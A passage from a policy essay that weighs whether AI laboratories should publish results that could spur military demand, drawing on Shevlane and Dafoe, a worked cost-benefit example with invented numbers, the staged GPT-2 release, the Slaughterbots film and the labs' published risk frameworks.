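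Disclosing software flaws usually does well on this test. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Research on enriching uranium in the 1960s is at the other extreme. Publishing it would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place much AI research closer to the uranium case than software flaws are, because misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

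They set aside "military instability" as outside their scope, so it is no surprise that a state buyer fits their scheme badly. A state is neither a criminal nor a programmer writing a patch, and it may want to be both. US Cyber Command has reasons to use the same model to find intruders and to break into other people's networks. When one state defends itself against another's new weapon, it often does so with a new weapon of its own, so the "patch" can start another round. (Shevlane and Dafoe note that even the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, which complicates their own example.)

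Money also changes who benefits from a publication. In their account, publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", among people skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A ministry needn't be in that zone, because it can hire a company that is. A military with money but few AI researchers may learn little from a technical paper and a lot from a video that shows it what to order. But a military that buys from a company has to deal with a seller who can set terms, which nobody can do with a criminal who has already downloaded the code.

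Their appendix on accidents fits militaries better than their main argument, which is about attackers. The appendix considers people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks, as a military does when it fields something too early. The main remedy is to fix the technology itself, perhaps before publishing. For a laboratory with software that recognizes targets, this could mean waiting until it knows the software's error rate and publishing it with the result.

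### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has software that keeps a drone following a vehicle after the drone loses contact with its pilot. A competitor will show something similar in six months. The laboratory thinks there is a 15 percent chance that publishing now would lead a military to field such software six months earlier. It estimates the harm at 10 units for each month of early use, after subtracting any benefits. The expected harm is 0.15 × 6 × 10, or 9 units.

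Publishing early also brings the benefits sooner. Suppose each month gained is worth 0.8 units to people working on defenses against such drones, 0.5 to the legislators and testers who oversee them, and 0.7 to public knowledge. That makes 2 units a month, or 12 over six months, which exceeds the harm by 3, so the laboratory should publish.

| Change to the invented estimates | Expected harm | Benefit | Result |
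|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 12 | +3, publish |
| Competitor would show it in 2 months | 3 | 4 | +1, publish |
| 25% chance of a military response | 15 | 12 | −3, hold back |
| Harm of 20 units a month | 18 | 12 | −6, hold back |
| Military use does net good, worth 5 units a month | −4.5 | 12 | +16.5, publish |
| Nobody else would show it for 24 months, and the benefits stop growing after 12 | 36 | 24 | −12, hold back |

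When a competitor is close behind, publishing does less harm and less good, but the right decision stays the same as long as both grow in proportion to time. The prospect that someone else will show the result soon is therefore a reason to think that the decision matters little, not a reason to publish. The laboratory should publish if the chance of a response, multiplied by the monthly harm, is less than the monthly benefit, which here means a chance below 20 percent.

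A long lead reverses the answer only because the benefits of early warning level off. Engineers who have finished a countermeasure gain nothing from another year's warning, while a weapon already in service can keep doing harm.

The harm per month is the estimate that most deserves work. If it rises from 10 units to a little over 13 and the other numbers stay the same, the answer reverses. Past cases give some guide to the chance of a military response, but well-informed people disagree about whether the harm is even above zero. A laboratory that hopes to sell to the military in question also has a reason to guess low, so it should get the number from someone with no stake in the sale. An average can also hide a small chance of disaster, since 10 units might represent a 1 percent chance of 1,000. A laboratory may reasonably give that chance more weight than the calculation does, particularly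 for the very capable systems that the race models are about.

### Ways to publish

Putting the limits beside the headline has almost no downside. If it lowered the chance of a military response in the example from 15 to 10 percent, the margin in favor of publishing would double, from 3 units to 6. But the limits have to be stated so that people who repeat the result repeat them too. Javorsek's caveats about AlphaDogfight didn't stop the defense secretary from celebrating the victory. "Program that knows its opponent's exact position beats pilot" would have been a better headline, though a duller one, because it includes the limit.

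A laboratory can also release a paper and the test data without a livestream, a famous human opponent or a film. Specialists lose little this way, but the general public loses more because few people read technical papers. The laboratory also gives up some of the publicity that attracts staff and customers, which I suspect is why the option is unpopular.

Briefing officials before publication makes sense when they have defenses to prepare, as with software flaws. But a private briefing also demonstrates the capability to the most likely buyer. If the laboratory in the example briefed the military and then never published, the chance of a response might stay at 15 percent while three-quarters of the benefits disappeared, turning a gain of 3 units into a loss of 6. A laboratory that briefs officials should therefore include legislators and weapons testers, and set a publication date before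 the briefings start.

GPT-2 is the best-known example of a delayed release. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model and released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI released the smallest version first to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

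OpenAI used the nine months to watch online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no real attempts, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement. If they are right, withholding the model helped to advertise it, at least to people without the skill to do much with it. Meanwhile, a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result. Two students at Brown University also reproduced it and published theirs, partly to show how easy it was to do.

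The GPT-2 release is weak evidence about military demand. OpenAI consulted policymakers in defense and intelligence, but it treated states mainly as possible sources of disinformation and said it couldn't easily monitor them. It expected the staged release to affect mostly actors with low or moderate skill. A nine-month delay may stop a spammer but have little effect on a ministry that plans its budget two years ahead.

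A laboratory that limits access delays wider release and chooses who gets the system first. This approach can fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and that the model itself leaked 12 days later. Choosing early users also gives the laboratory power, and testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers. Such a board could also ensure that if a military gets early access, independent critics of military AI get it too.

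A laboratory that chooses its users can also set contract terms for them. OpenAI's agreement with its research partners on GPT-2 limited them to approved uses and barred them from passing the model on. They had to report every four weeks and submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. Universities accepted these terms, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a large military can object to much less demanding ones. Contracts also bind only customers, so they don't restrict a foreign officer who watches the demonstration and orders something similar from another company.

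I think a laboratory should publish most results in full, with the test conditions in the headline and without a spectacle. Delay and limited access are worth their drawbacks only when the result would show that something widely thought impossible can be done, or when the laboratory would be revealing a usable weapon that defenders need time to prepare for.

### When a warning looks like an advertisement

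People who fear a technology also stage demonstrations of it. In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film. In it, a fictional chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes faces and carries an explosive, and has it attack a mannequin. Later, unknown attackers use such drones to murder politicians and students. The filmmakers created all the drones with computer graphics.

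Russell told Crowder that he wanted to reach the public and also "the military, State Department, diplomats", after a senior Pentagon official had assured him that robots wouldn't take over the world as in the *Terminator* films. The official had misunderstood Russell's concern, which was that a buyer can launch as many autonomous weapons as it can afford. The production company came up with the sales presentation, which was effective filmmaking but turned a warning to generals into a pitch, with low cost and large numbers as the selling points. In the interview Russell added that the necessary AI already existed, that a wartime crash program could probably produce such weapons in under two years, and that he knew of no effective defense. In Bostrom's terms, the film and the interview draw attention to a potent possibility.

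More than two million people watched the film, and campaigners screened it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. The following April a Swiss government drone center, referring to the film, set off a three-gram explosive charge against a model head and concluded that a person would have very little chance of surviving. The film led at least one government body to test the idea, although the center was studying a threat and not ordering a weapon.

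The film also drew a reply from Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He called the film "very much science fiction" in an extract posted by CNAS (2017). He thought that defenses against small drones were already in development and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Scharre (2018) returned to the argument in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. A Defense Department information center reposted the essay that May, so the debate reached military readers along with the case against the film. Scharre observed that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen, partly because they disagree about "how human institutions react to technology" (quoted in CNAS, 2018). AI researchers have the same difficulty when they predict a military's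 reaction to their work, since their expertise is in the technology.

No known purchase can be traced to *Slaughterbots*, and the film probably wasn't needed to interest anyone in small armed drones. Its makers announced on the page for their 2021 sequel, *If Human*, that autonomous weapons "have arrived", so the film's warning had not prevented them. A laboratory that warns people about its own model takes a greater risk than a filmmaker, because its demonstration is real and a viewer can ask to buy what it shows. It can lower the risk by showing the model's failures and the defenses against it as prominently as the attack.

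### What the laboratories' frameworks cover

Several laboratories now publish frameworks that explain how they judge dangerous capabilities. These frameworks mostly describe risks other than a demonstration's effect on military demand, though they would be an obvious place to estimate it.

States appear in the capability thresholds of Anthropic's policy mainly as possible backers of people who misuse or steal a model. An earlier version came closer to treating them as users themselves. Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July 2026 version has a threshold for models that automate research in fields, such as weapons development, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, but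 for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. These thresholds all concern what a model can do for someone who has it, so they don't cover a ministry that watches a demonstration and then places a lawful order with another company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), introduced in May, explains how the company's practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. Its risk process applies to models that the company has deployed to outsiders and, in some cases, internally. A video of an unreleased model would probably not trigger this process, even though a video can influence a general as much as a release can.

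Some of the mechanisms for a pause already exist. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Outside reviewers have also begun to count military work against the laboratories. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging source of harm, and criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The institute funded *Slaughterbots*, so it is not neutral on the subject, and its criticism concerns military partnerships rather than the publication of results.

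A laboratory could do better without a new framework. Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports in which it explains whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, with sensitive details removed. It could add a page on which it names the militaries likely to react to a result, estimates how much sooner they would act because of it, and describes what it did to make the result's limits clear. A year later, it could compare that page with what those militaries had bought.
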